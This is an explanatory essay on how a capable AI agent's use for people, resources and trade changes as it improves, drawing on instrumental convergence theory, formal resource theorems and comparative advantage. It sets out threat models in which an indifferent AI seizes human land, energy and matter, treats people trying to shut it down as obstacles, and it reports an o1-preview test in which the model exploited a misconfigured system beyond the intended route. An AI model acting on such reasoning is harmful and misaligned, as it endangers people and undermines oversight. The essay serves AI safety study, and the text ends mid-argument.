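# How an AI agent's use for people, other agents and resources changes as it grows more capable

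## What makes something useful to an agent?

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers. People are agents, and software that plans towards a goal can be one too. Agents seldom achieve their goals alone. They employ others, trade with them, learn from them and fight them, and they use up materials. How much reason an agent has to do these things depends partly on what it can already do for itself, so its use for the people and things around it may change as it grows more capable. Capability here means the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, which grows with skill, better technology, speed, foresight and a strong position relative to others.

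Most of the interest in this question comes from worries about AI. One hope is that people will be safe even if AI systems outdo them at nearly every task, because the systems will still need them as workers, customers or mechanics. Whether that hope is justified depends on what "needing" means, since one being can be useful to another in several different ways.

### Ends and means

A thing has final value to an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent values it as a means to something else. For most people, money has instrumental value and their children have final value. A thing can have both kinds of value. For example, parents may also value their children's help with fixing a phone.

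In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent cannot be counted on to give people final value. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, an AI's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate digits of pi. Such an agent is indifferent to people in the sense that its final goals do not depend on what happens to them, so any value people have for it is instrumental.

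Instrumental values are easier to predict than final ones. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems with harmless-looking goals would still tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves and gather resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy, as Omohundro (2009) said in *AGI-08 Talk*. An agent with an arbitrary goal has no built-in concern about whom it hurts in getting these resources.

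Bostrom kept the idea but dropped the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, even though people with very different aims all have reason to do it. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

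This claim holds for most goals, but it has exceptions. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of someone who cares a great deal about one particular oak tree. That person won't cut it down for timber, even though doing so would serve most other goals. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a stranger exception. If two AIs have the same goal, the weaker one may have reason to destroy itself and let the stronger one pursue it, because the weaker AI values its survival only as a means to that goal.

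Researchers also disagree about how much the thesis predicts. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney made it precise by treating an agent's final goals as randomly drawn. Something is then a convergent goal if the agent would more likely than not have reason to pursue it. Tarsney found that power passes this test in several versions, but he also proved that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. He notes that earlier theorems about resources and about POWER (a formal measure of how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals) rest on fairly specific assumptions about goals and environments. His own framework assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the plan with the best average result, judged by its own goals.

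### Measuring usefulness

"Useful" can be given a fairly exact meaning. Take the best plan open to an agent that has some thing X, take the best plan open to it without X, and subtract:

instrumental value of X = value of the best plan with X − value of the best plan without X

Decision theorists value information by how much it improves an agent's decisions. Bostrom gives the standard definition, in which a piece of information is worth the expected result of the best decision made with it minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. Information that would never alter a decision is therefore worth nothing. Tarsney similarly values an agent's whole position by the best expected utility the agent can get from there. The same subtraction extends easily to a helper, a machine or a lump of ore.

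The word "best" matters on both sides of the minus sign, because it is easy to overrate a thing's usefulness by comparing it with doing nothing instead of with the next best way of doing the job. In an example from Arbital, you could pay one seller $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco, which might well be better than staying at home. If another seller wants $400 for the same trip, the expensive offer adds nothing to your best plan.

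Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent's success is scored from 0 to 100. It scores 50 alone and 80 with human help, so the help adds 30 points. Later, the agent has improved and scores 95 alone and 97 with help, so the same help adds only 2. Suppose also that wages, supervision and time spent waiting for slower colleagues subtract 3 points whenever the agent uses help. At first, help still raises its score from 50 to 77. After the agent improves, help lowers its score from 95 to 94, so it has reason to stop using it. The people have not become worse at their work and may even have improved, because the drop from 30 to 2 came entirely from what the agent learned to do without them.

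Help adds little in that example partly because of the ceiling of 100, which leaves an agent at 95 little room to improve. Suppose instead that the goal is open-ended, such as making as many of something as possible, and that the more capable agent makes 5,000 alone and 5,400 with help. The help now adds 8% rather than 60%, but the gain has risen from 30 to 400. If the agent still had to give up only 3 to get the help, it would be foolish to refuse. It would probably have to give up more than before, though, since the resources that go to its helpers could have gone into making more of the thing. A widening gap in ability therefore doesn't settle whether help is worth having, which also depends on what the help adds and what it displaces.

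### Substitutes and complements

As an agent grows more capable, it usually does better both with X and without it. The worth of X is the difference between the two, so it rises if the agent's performance with X improves more and falls if its performance without X improves more.

Economists call a new ability a substitute for X if it does the job that X used to do, which makes X less valuable. For example, a translator's services are worth less to someone who has learned the language. If the ability instead lets the agent do more with X, the two are complements, and X gains value.

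Uranium complements knowledge of nuclear physics. An agent without that knowledge might score 50 on its goals whether or not it owns a uranium mine, so the mine is worth nothing to it. If the agent learns to build reactors, it might score 60 without the mine and 90 with it. The mine is then worth 30, even though the ore hasn't changed. Bostrom makes the general point that a resource's value to an agent depends on what its technology lets it do with that resource. He argues that with mature technology, plain matter and energy could serve almost any goal, whether as computers, backup systems or defences.

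Arbital distinguishes broad strategies from narrow ones, which helps identify which of an agent's means are likely to lose value as it improves. "Acquire resources" is broad, and it is hard to think of a plan that does better by having none. "Acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is narrow, and somebody is quite likely to find a better way. Human labour looks more like mining with pickaxes, because it is one particular way of getting things done and a sufficiently capable agent may have others.

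That is a reason to expect substitution eventually, though not at every step. An AI system that learns to design promising drugs faster than anyone can test them has more use for laboratory staff than before, at least until it can also run the laboratory. Substitution can also work in the opposite direction, since, as Bostrom observes, an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own.

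### Four roles for one being

Uranium just sits there. People are more complicated, because a single person can matter to an agent in several capacities at once.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) derives most of these universal drives from an imaginary chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot has reason to earn money and hire chess tutors, so people are workers and trading partners to it. It also has reason to stop a roboticist who means to unplug it, because it couldn't win any games while unplugged, and to that extent people are a threat. Other agents have resources and information the robot could use. It might get the resources by trade, manipulation, theft or murder, and the information by trade or spying.

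The remaining capacity is as a physical resource. People are made of matter, occupy land and use energy that could go elsewhere. The best-known statement of this comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006) that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

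In the chapter, the line comes at the end of a passage about an AI that already has molecular nanotechnology and can rearrange the matter of the solar system unopposed, though people often repeat it as if it held for any AI with the wrong goals. Yudkowsky says that such an AI would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. It doesn't need people's cooperation and has no reason to fear their resistance, but it can use their atoms. A weaker AI with the same goals would differ in all three respects. In a later version, which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes and replies to, Yudkowsky makes the point in economic terms, saying that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost to an AI that wants only paperclips.

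Something can matter to an agent in four roles: as a worker or trading partner, as a threat or obstacle, as matter and energy, or as a source of information. The importance of one role can change without the others changing in the same way.

The worker's value tends to fall as the agent finds substitutes, while the value of matter and energy tends to rise as the agent finds uses for them, as happened with the uranium. The value of information is harder to predict, because better sensors can replace an informant, but an agent with more options may also have more decisions that a given fact could change.

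The threat is unusual because its value to the agent is negative. Bostrom notes that in the textbook model, information is never worth less than zero. This is because an agent can always ignore a fact it has no use for, but it cannot always ignore a person, who may act without being asked. Growing capability can make the threat larger or smaller. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that people switch the agent off and leave it with nothing. The agent's expected loss is 5 if it could otherwise have reached 50, and 9.5 if it could have reached 95, so a more capable agent has more to lose. But it may also be harder to switch off. If the chance drops to one in a hundred, the expected loss falls below 1.

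An agent that has less use for people will not necessarily leave them alone. In the earlier example, the agent reaches 95 by itself and 97 with help costing 3. "By itself" meant that people did not work for the agent but still lived on their land and ran their power stations. A third plan is to take the land, the power and the materials, which would bring the agent to 99 after subtracting its losses from any fight. When it was less capable, the agent would have lost the fight and would not have known how to use what it took. That plan might have left it at 20, far below the 77 it got from cooperating and paying for the help. Once the agent is more capable, taking the resources is its best plan, better even than getting help for free, which would bring it to 97. Arbital makes the same point about an AI that makes paperclips: trading with humans may yield more paperclips than doing nothing,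 but fewer than turning the humans into better machinery.

The sea squirt, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote, offers a small natural example of a thing passing from one role to another. Its larva swims until it finds a good rock, then attaches itself there for life. It then has little need of its brain for getting around, and it digests part of that brain.

None of this applies in the same way to an agent that values people for their own sake. Like the owner of the oak tree, it would regard losing them as bad even if it could build something useful from the materials.

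### Capable compared with whom?

An agent can become more capable in absolute or relative terms, and these changes affect the four roles differently. Absolute capability is what an agent can bring about, regardless of who else is around. Relative capability is how that compares with what others can do, especially those who might resist or compete with the agent.

Whether an agent needs human engineers depends largely on its absolute capability, in this case whether it can do the engineering itself. The same is true of whether it has any use for uranium. Whether people can stop it depends on its relative capability. If an AI system becomes ten times better at everything while the people and machines watching over it improve just as much, it may no longer need the engineers but may be no closer to being able to push them aside. An agent can also gain relative capability without learning anything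 new if its rivals become less capable.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define the capability–control gap as the consequential capabilities of AI systems at a given time minus the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the subtraction is shorthand and can't be computed. They also warn against judging safety by the gap's direction alone, because a growing gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety and a steady one may have been unsafe all along.

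Relative capability also affects how well the convergence thesis predicts behaviour. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power than about agents of middling relative power. Bostrom makes his strongest claims about what he calls a singleton, here a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals or opposition. He is more cautious about agents among equals. A latecomer may find nothing left worth pursuing if competitors have already secured the accessible resources, and he says that the strategic considerations among several powerful agents are not yet well understood.

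He concludes that people might be able to arrange things so that an AI whose only goal is digits of pi gets the most digits by promoting human welfare, and it would then behave well. But if circumstances changed and it expected more digits from destroying humanity than from continuing to cooperate, it would turn on people at once, even though its goal had not changed.

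## Does a more capable agent want more resources, or fewer?

An agent that becomes more capable could want fewer resources than before, or far more. A good carpenter, for example, needs less wood than a beginner to make the same shelves, but can also use offcuts that a beginner would throw away and take on jobs that a beginner wouldn't attempt. If the agent is indifferent to people, how much it wants matters to them because they live among the things it might want.

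In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) made one of the earliest attempts to turn the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom into theorems. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They admit that the theorems are easy to prove and will look trivial to anyone who already found the arguments obvious. The model is still useful because it shows what an agent has to be like for the conclusion to follow.

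### Cheap lunches

The model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step, every region is in some state, and the agent chooses an action for each region. The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on which resources it has sent there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. "Resource" is meant very broadly and includes machines and techniques. The model can also represent space travel, by including a region where the agent can do nothing until it has obtained and spent a particular resource.

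The agent gives the final state of each region a value and adds the values up:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent then follows the feasible plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state the region could be in.

An action is null if it leaves the agent with no resources beyond those it put in. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that returns whatever resources go into it and at some point yields something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind activities such as building solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate at least that much. Solar panels don't strictly meet their definition, though, because it requires every step to return the resources it used. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources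 that the plan leaves spare.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i and has a best plan that leaves the region alone. If a compatible cheap lunch is available there, the agent can add it without disturbing the rest of the plan, and its total utility stays the same because what happens in region i doesn't affect it. This gives Theorem 1: at least one best plan includes a non-null action in region i. The theorem only establishes a tie, so an agent that leaves the region alone may do just as well.

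Theorem 2 breaks the tie. Let u be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without drawing on region i. Now suppose there is a better plan b for those other regions, so that

U(b) > u,

and suppose that b needs extra resources, which a compatible cheap lunch in region i would supply. Then every best plan includes a non-null action in region i. The proof takes a few lines. Region i contributes some constant uᵢ whatever happens to it, so eating the lunch and following b gives U(b) + uᵢ, while no plan that leaves the region alone can beat u + uᵢ.

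Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about region i to some extent. Let Δuᵢ be the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and the worst state of the region. If

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ,

then every best plan still includes a non-null action there, because even the worst possible damage costs the agent less than it gains elsewhere.

If b is the best such plan, U(b) − u is the instrumental value of what region i can supply. Theorem 2 therefore applies when that value is positive, and Theorem 3 applies when it exceeds all the final value at stake in the region.

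"Non-null" is a mild condition, which an agent could meet by buying grain from the people who live in a region. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser had argued that trade and cooperation are also convergent goals, and the agent in the model does trade, as long as trading brings in more than taking. Concluding that the agent will strip a region also requires assuming that stripping is possible and worthwhile. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, includes this condition in stating that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are useful enough to be worth extracting.

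### Where capability enters

The theorems have no variable for capability, which enters only through the list of feasible plans. A weak agent may know of nothing it could do in a region that would be worth the effort, so there is no cheap lunch and it leaves the region alone, no matter how little it cares about what is there. If the agent later works out how to refine ore there or get past a fence, the theorems apply.

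Adding options can't make an agent's best plan worse if the old plans stay available at the same value and cost. Sienicki and Sienicki state this as an inequality, and add that the best plan may be no better than before. They also note that acquiring things in the real world takes time and may provoke other people to respond. An acquisition may not be worthwhile if it involves heavy losses along the way.

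But capability also raises u. An agent that learns to build fusion reactors may have less to gain from sunny land than before. The theorems therefore show that an indifferent agent takes whatever resources are worth taking, but not that more resources become worth taking as the agent grows more capable.

### Eight bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and some regions may count for more than others.

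In the smallest interesting case, people live in region h, whose four bits are 1011. The only other region contains 0000. The agent gets one point for each 1 in that other region, is indifferent to h and starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn two of the four 0s in the region it cares about to get the energy to turn the other two into 1s, which scores 2. If it burns all four bits in h, it has enough energy to turn every 0 elsewhere into a 1, which scores 4. Burning only some of h scores at most 3. The best plan therefore leaves people with XXXX. In the terms of Theorem 2, u is 2 and U(b) is 4. What the people had written in their four bits makes no difference, because burning a 1 releases as much energy as burning a 0.

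Now suppose that the agent cares about h, which reads 1111, and that each 1 there is worth w points. Leaving h alone gives 4w + 2 points and burning all of it gives 4, so the agent spares h if w is more than half a point and burns it if w is less. This is the threshold in Theorem 3, because the agent can lose at most 4w in h and gain at most 2 elsewhere.

A high w doesn't mean people get what they want, though. Suppose they like their region to read 1010, and the agent scores 2 points for each 1 in h and 1 point for each 1 elsewhere. Leaving h alone would score 6. The best plan burns three of the 0s elsewhere, turns the remaining one into a 1 and rewrites h as 1111, for a score of 9. The agent values the people's region twice as much as the other one and still erases the pattern they liked. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the general lesson that the agent in the Bit Universe never leaves region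 h as it was, but either uses it up or remakes it to suit its own values.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) calls the first half of that claim plausible but hardly new. An agent that cares nothing for humanity would treat it badly, just as he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. On the second half, he sees no reason to expect designers, who have to set the weights, to give the human region a low one. If they gave it a high one, the theorems would predict resources flowing into it. The 1010 example suggests that this answer is too quick, because a high weight on the wrong description of the region does little for the people in it. The Bit Universe can't show whether designers can get the description right, because that depends on how AI systems acquire their goals.

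Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the related point that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The model can represent someone like him as an agent for whom Δuᵢ is large nearly everywhere, in which case Theorem 3 yields no prediction about him. His example does show how much depends on the assumption of indifference.

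Other formal work gives resources a smaller role. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards leaving less up to chance and preserving its own desires. By Thorstad's account, the only other bias Gallow lists is towards keeping options open, so gathering resources isn't on the list. Tarsney comes somewhat closer to including resources. If money, energy and computing power make an agent better at achieving any end it might have, then having more of them increases its power in one of the senses in which he found power to be a convergent goal. He calls the link to resources tenuous, because hardly anything helps with literally every end.

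Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge several limits of their model. It assumes an agent that finds the best possible plan, which would take something close to omniscience, so it doesn't show when an agent of limited intelligence would begin to behave this way. It treats rival agents as part of the environment, assuming that the agent can predict what its actions will do in a region even if someone there is trying to outwit it. The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, which makes harm to the agent awkward to represent. Two further simplifications affect how many resources the agent wants. Only the final state counts, so the model penalizes neither delay nor effort.

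*Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a blog post that explains the paper in plain words, originally described the instrumental convergence thesis as proven. A commenter objected that mathematics can't prove a thesis about real agents. The commenter said that people can instead describe toy worlds where something like convergence happens, then ask how much the result depends on the details and how closely the toy world resembles reality. The commenter still expected the effect to appear in a wide range of toy worlds and to matter outside them.

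### Plenty of room elsewhere

One popular reason for expecting powerful AI systems to leave people alone is that space is full of resources. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Tipler (2015) confidently argues that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, whereas AI systems suit the conditions of space and will have the whole universe to expand into, so they "will leave the Earth, and never look back." He compares the Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where our species began and which, he says, almost all of us left.

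Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent would ignore the Earth only if the Earth weren't worth the trouble of exploiting, and that having more energy elsewhere doesn't establish this. Their agent chooses an action for every region, so it can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt and in Kansas at the same time. They find it hard to believe that the Earth isn't worth exploiting, given how easily humans have made a living here. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living things on an average square metre hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. By these figures, burning the whole biosphere would yield only as much energy as ten days of sunshine on the same land, so the lasting value to the agent would be in the land and its sunlight.

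Tipler could answer that machines sent to one place can't also be in another, so a growing fleet would go to the richest sites first. This is a fair point that the model doesn't properly capture. But going to richer sites first would only delay the use of the Earth's resources, and an AI that people built would start its expansion on the Earth, where its first factories and power stations would already be.

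### A sliver of sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, disputes the abundance argument using the example of a Dyson shell, a set of collectors that surrounds the Sun and catches all of its light. He argues that AI systems that built one would not leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, even though the gap would lose them almost no energy.

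The cost is easy to calculate. The Earth catches as much light as a disc with its own radius r would, and at the Earth's distance d from the Sun the light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The share that reaches us is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave Earth this light to asking Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to send the money. He also couldn't give $77 to everyone who might ask, because he would run out before making three billion such gifts.

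Yudkowsky repeatedly insists that the essay makes only a narrow claim, which is that the size of the solar system doesn't by itself protect anyone. An agent that gives the Earth no final value does slightly worse by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach it. If the agent did give people some final value, it wouldn't need a large solar system to provide for them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight falling on the Earth. Growing their food would take considerably more.

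For a wholly indifferent agent with an open-ended goal, the argument seems to me only partly right if it leaves out the material and effort needed to close the gap in the Dyson shell. The last piece would yield very little compared with the whole, but it would also need very little material, so if the rest of the shell was worth building, this piece probably is too. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, thousands of times as much power as humanity now uses, so the yield isn't small in absolute terms either. If people made this piece unusually hard to build by fighting for it, its small share of the total would be a reason to leave the gap open, but an agent that can build a Dyson shell probably has little to fear from them.

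The smallness of the share matters much more if the agent isn't quite indifferent. By Theorem 3, an agent that values energy in direct proportion to its amount will take the Earth's sunlight if a living Earth is worth less to it than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of everything the Sun provides. If the Earth is worth more than that, the agent has reason to leave the gap, so very slight concern would be enough. Several commenters on the essay made this argument. One pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times the $77. Another replied that caring a little may not be enough, because an agent willing to pay a dollar for your survival won't save you if your survival costs two. The problem with the 1010 pattern also applies here, since an agent may care slightly about something close to human life and spend its small share of sunlight on a version that we wouldn't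 recognise or want.

### When more is worth less

All this assumes that more is always better. People usually value an extra pound less when they are rich, and some of their goals can be fully met. If a powerful agent's goals were like that, it might lose interest in the Earth once it had plenty.

The table compares four imaginary agents that get different amounts of utility from x units of a resource. It shows how much utility one more unit adds for each agent, and where each stops acquiring more if acquiring a unit always reduces its utility by a fixed amount.

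| Utility from x units | Worth of one more, holding 1 | Holding 100 | Holding 1,000,000 | Stops at, if each costs 0.001 | Stops at, if each costs 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 1 | 1 | 1 | never | never |
| Logarithmic: ln x | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Bounded: x / (x + 1) | 0.17 | 0.0001 | 0.000000000001 | about 31 | 999 |
| Capped: x up to 10, then flat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

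The logarithmic agent values each new unit of resources less than the one before, but always above zero. The bounded agent also gains something from every new unit, even though its utility can't exceed 1. If acquiring resources had no downside, both would keep taking them until none were left, just as the linear agent would. Only the capped agent would stop once it reached its cap.

This changes when an agent must give something up to acquire resources, and the difference is large for the two agents in the middle. But more capable agents tend to give up less for each unit. When a unit requires giving up a thousandth as much, the logarithmic agent wants a thousand times as many units and the bounded agent about thirty times as many. An agent that seems to want no more resources may just have to give up too much to get them.

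Diminishing returns have a stronger effect on an agent's willingness to gamble. Suppose each agent has a million units and can try to double them at the risk of losing everything. The linear agent accepts if the risk is below one in two. The bounded agent accepts only if the risk is below about one in two million, because it already has nearly all the utility it could ever have and doubling its holdings would add very little. The logarithmic agent refuses at any risk, because having nothing would be infinitely bad for it. Thorstad lists bounded utility and risk aversion among the simple ways designers might stop an agent from robbing one region to enrich another. That seems right if the robbery is dangerous to the robber. But if the agent is strong enough to rob safely, a bounded utility function gives it no reason to hold back, and may even give it a reason to act against people if it regards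 them as the most likely cause of losing what it has.

Mixed goals are a further difficulty. Yudkowsky expects training to give an AI perhaps a hundred different wants, and thinks it likely that at least one will be open-ended, so that the agent can always do a little better by using more energy. Once the other wants are met, the agent would use everything left over for the open-ended one. The logic is sound, but the premise that at least one want would be open-ended is a guess about how training works, and he offers it as a sketch.

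### Making sure of ten paperclips

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that even an agent with a capped goal, which looks safe because it should stop once it has enough, might never stop. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After apparently making them, it can't be completely certain that there are ten, because it may have miscounted or its sensors or memory may be faulty. Becoming more certain is always worth more to it than doing nothing, so it keeps building whatever would help it check. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion.

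As a made-up example, say the agent is 99% sure after the first count, and every recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises its chance of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009, and so on. The gains never reach zero, but they total no more than 0.01. The agent keeps recounting only because nothing else matters to it and recounting has no downside.

If the agent loses 0.0001 with each recount, it stops after two. A more capable agent might lose only a hundred-thousandth as much per recount, and it would stop after seven. So easier checking adds only five recounts in this case. It would be more alarming if each recount needed ten times the machinery of the one before, because seven recounts would then take over a million times as much machinery as the first alone.

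Seizing machinery could also put the paperclips at risk. Suppose an eighth recount would require seizing a data centre, with a one-in-a-million chance that somebody smashes the paperclips in the struggle. The recount would improve the agent's odds by less than one in a billion, so the risk would outweigh the gain. This answers Bostrom's argument when the agent faces serious opposition. It is less reassuring when the agent could take the data centre with only a one-in-a-trillion risk.

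Designers could also penalise effort by subtracting from the agent's score for every unit of energy it uses. That gives even a strong agent a reason to stop, provided that the penalty covers energy used by anything it builds as well as its own. Otherwise, the option that takes the least effort might be to build a tireless helper. Yudkowsky raises this possibility about lazy agents in general. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise it about agents that accept any good-enough plan, since a plan that begins by building a powerful maximiser may well qualify.

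Impatience can also limit the resources an agent wants. An agent that discounts the future by 10% a year gives a result thirty years away only about 4% of its full weight, so a project that takes that long has to return some 24 times the resources put into it to be worth starting. That rules out many large, slow projects, such as building a Dyson shell. But if the agent becomes able to finish the same project in three years, a return of 1.4 times is enough. An agent that must have ten paperclips by noon tomorrow has no use for anything after noon, but until then it would use whatever it could get to improve its chances, and a very capable agent could get a lot by noon.

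Some goals have a definite end but require an unknown amount of resources. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers for the search. A single proof would satisfy the machine, but it doesn't know how much computing it will need to find one. A machine that was better at mathematics might need only a few computers.

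Even if modest agents are possible, companies might not settle for them. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. In his example, OpenAI would regard that AI as a failure and build another. He thinks that training AI systems on hard problems makes them tenacious, and his evidence is a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The target computer had failed to start, so the model found a misconfigured control system on the test network and used it to start a new copy of the target that would output the answer. The test is good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence of resource-seeking, since the model took the access it needed for a single task and the task then ended.

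### Thrift and new uses

The table does not yet reflect that the carpenter got more out of each plank. Suppose one unit of a resource makes e units of whatever the agent wants, and e rises as the agent's technology improves. Acquiring a unit of the resource still costs 0.001.

The linear agent wants none of the resource while e is below 0.001 and all of it once e is above that, so further improvement makes no difference. The logarithmic agent wants 1,000 units however efficient it becomes, because each unit does more for it but it also needs the next one less, and the two effects cancel exactly. The bounded agent wants more when the resource first becomes worth using, then less as it gets better at using it. It takes nothing while e is below 0.001, a maximum of 250 units when e is 0.004, about 31 when e is 1, and about 3 when e is 100.

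If most of an agent's goals were like that, an intermediate level of technology might be more dangerous for the resource's owner than a very high one. But this holds only for one resource with one use. The same improvement that saves copper may make sand valuable, and demand for sand would then follow the same curve from the start. Human history gives mixed evidence. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made it worth burning for many more purposes.

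As an agent grows more capable, it usually gets better at acquiring resources as well as using them. If the bounded agent goes from e = 1 to e = 100, and the effort needed to acquire a unit also falls to a thousandth of what it was, the agent takes about 100 units instead of 31. It uses each unit far more efficiently but takes about three times as many, because acquisition improved more than use did.

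## Would a far more capable agent still trade with humans?

An agent that wants more resources can buy them as well as take them, and it can pay people for work it would otherwise have to do itself. Economists have a standard reason, called comparative advantage, to expect such trade even when one side is better at everything. David Ricardo published the idea in 1817, using cloth and wine from England and Portugal as his example. Some people think it makes advanced AI much less worrying. They argue that if trade helps both sides however unequal they are, even a vastly more capable AI would do better by trading with people than by ignoring them.

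### Better at everything and still buying

Suppose that an AI and a person can both write programs and repair machines, and that the AI is faster at both.

| | Programs in a day | Repairs in a day | Programs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

An agent has a comparative advantage in making a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would. In the time the AI takes to do one repair, it could write five programs. In the time the person takes to do one, they could write only a quarter of a program. The person therefore gives up less for each repair and has the comparative advantage in repairs, even though the AI does them five times as fast.

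Suppose the AI and the person would each spend half the day writing programs and half doing repairs if they worked alone. If they trade instead, the person spends the whole day on repairs and trades two of those repairs for two of the AI's programs.

| | Alone | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 50 programs, 10 repairs | 58 programs, 10 repairs |
| Person | 0.5 programs, 2 repairs | 2 programs, 2 repairs |

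Buying two repairs frees a tenth of the AI's day. It writes ten programs in that time and gives two of them in exchange for the repairs, so both sides end the day with as many repairs as before and more programs. Any price between a quarter of a program and five programs per repair would leave both better off. Yudkowsky doesn't think trade will save anyone, but he accepts that both sides can gain from it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he works through a similar case with hot dogs and buns, in which trade saves the more productive country one hour of work out of 26 and the less productive country five out of 50.

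The AI also still gains from the bargain if it becomes ten times as fast at both jobs. Each repair it does itself still takes the time it needs to write five programs, so buying two repairs for two programs still leaves it eight programs better off. But those eight programs now add 1.6% to the 500 it writes alone, down from 16% when it wrote 50.

If the AI improves faster at repairs than at programming, the two sides could end up giving up the same number of programs per repair, and neither would gain from trade. If its repairs improved even more, the person should switch to programming. So there is nearly always something to trade, but it may not be worth much. The AI will never give more for a day of human work than the value of the time that work saves it. The person's four repairs save it a fifth of a day at first, and a fiftieth after the tenfold improvement.

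The economist Noah Smith grants that AI may one day be better than people at every conceivable task, but he still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs. He argues that something, such as the supply of chips, will always limit how many AIs there are, so every AI will be busy with the most valuable work available. Using one to draw portraits would take it away from something more important, so the portraits would be left to people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes Smith's argument and disputes it.

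### What the bargain takes for granted

The tables are based on four unstated assumptions: dealing with each other uses few resources, the person produces more than their upkeep costs, neither side can seize what the other works with, and both sides continue to exist.

Dealing with someone takes time. In the example, the AI's gain of eight programs is at first worth just under two hours of its time, so it should refuse the trade if finding the person, explaining the job and checking the result takes longer than that. Once the AI is ten times as fast, the same eight programs are worth less than twelve minutes. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. This objection seems somewhat overstated, because a faster AI can presumably also write instructions faster, and it can do something else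 while the person reads them.

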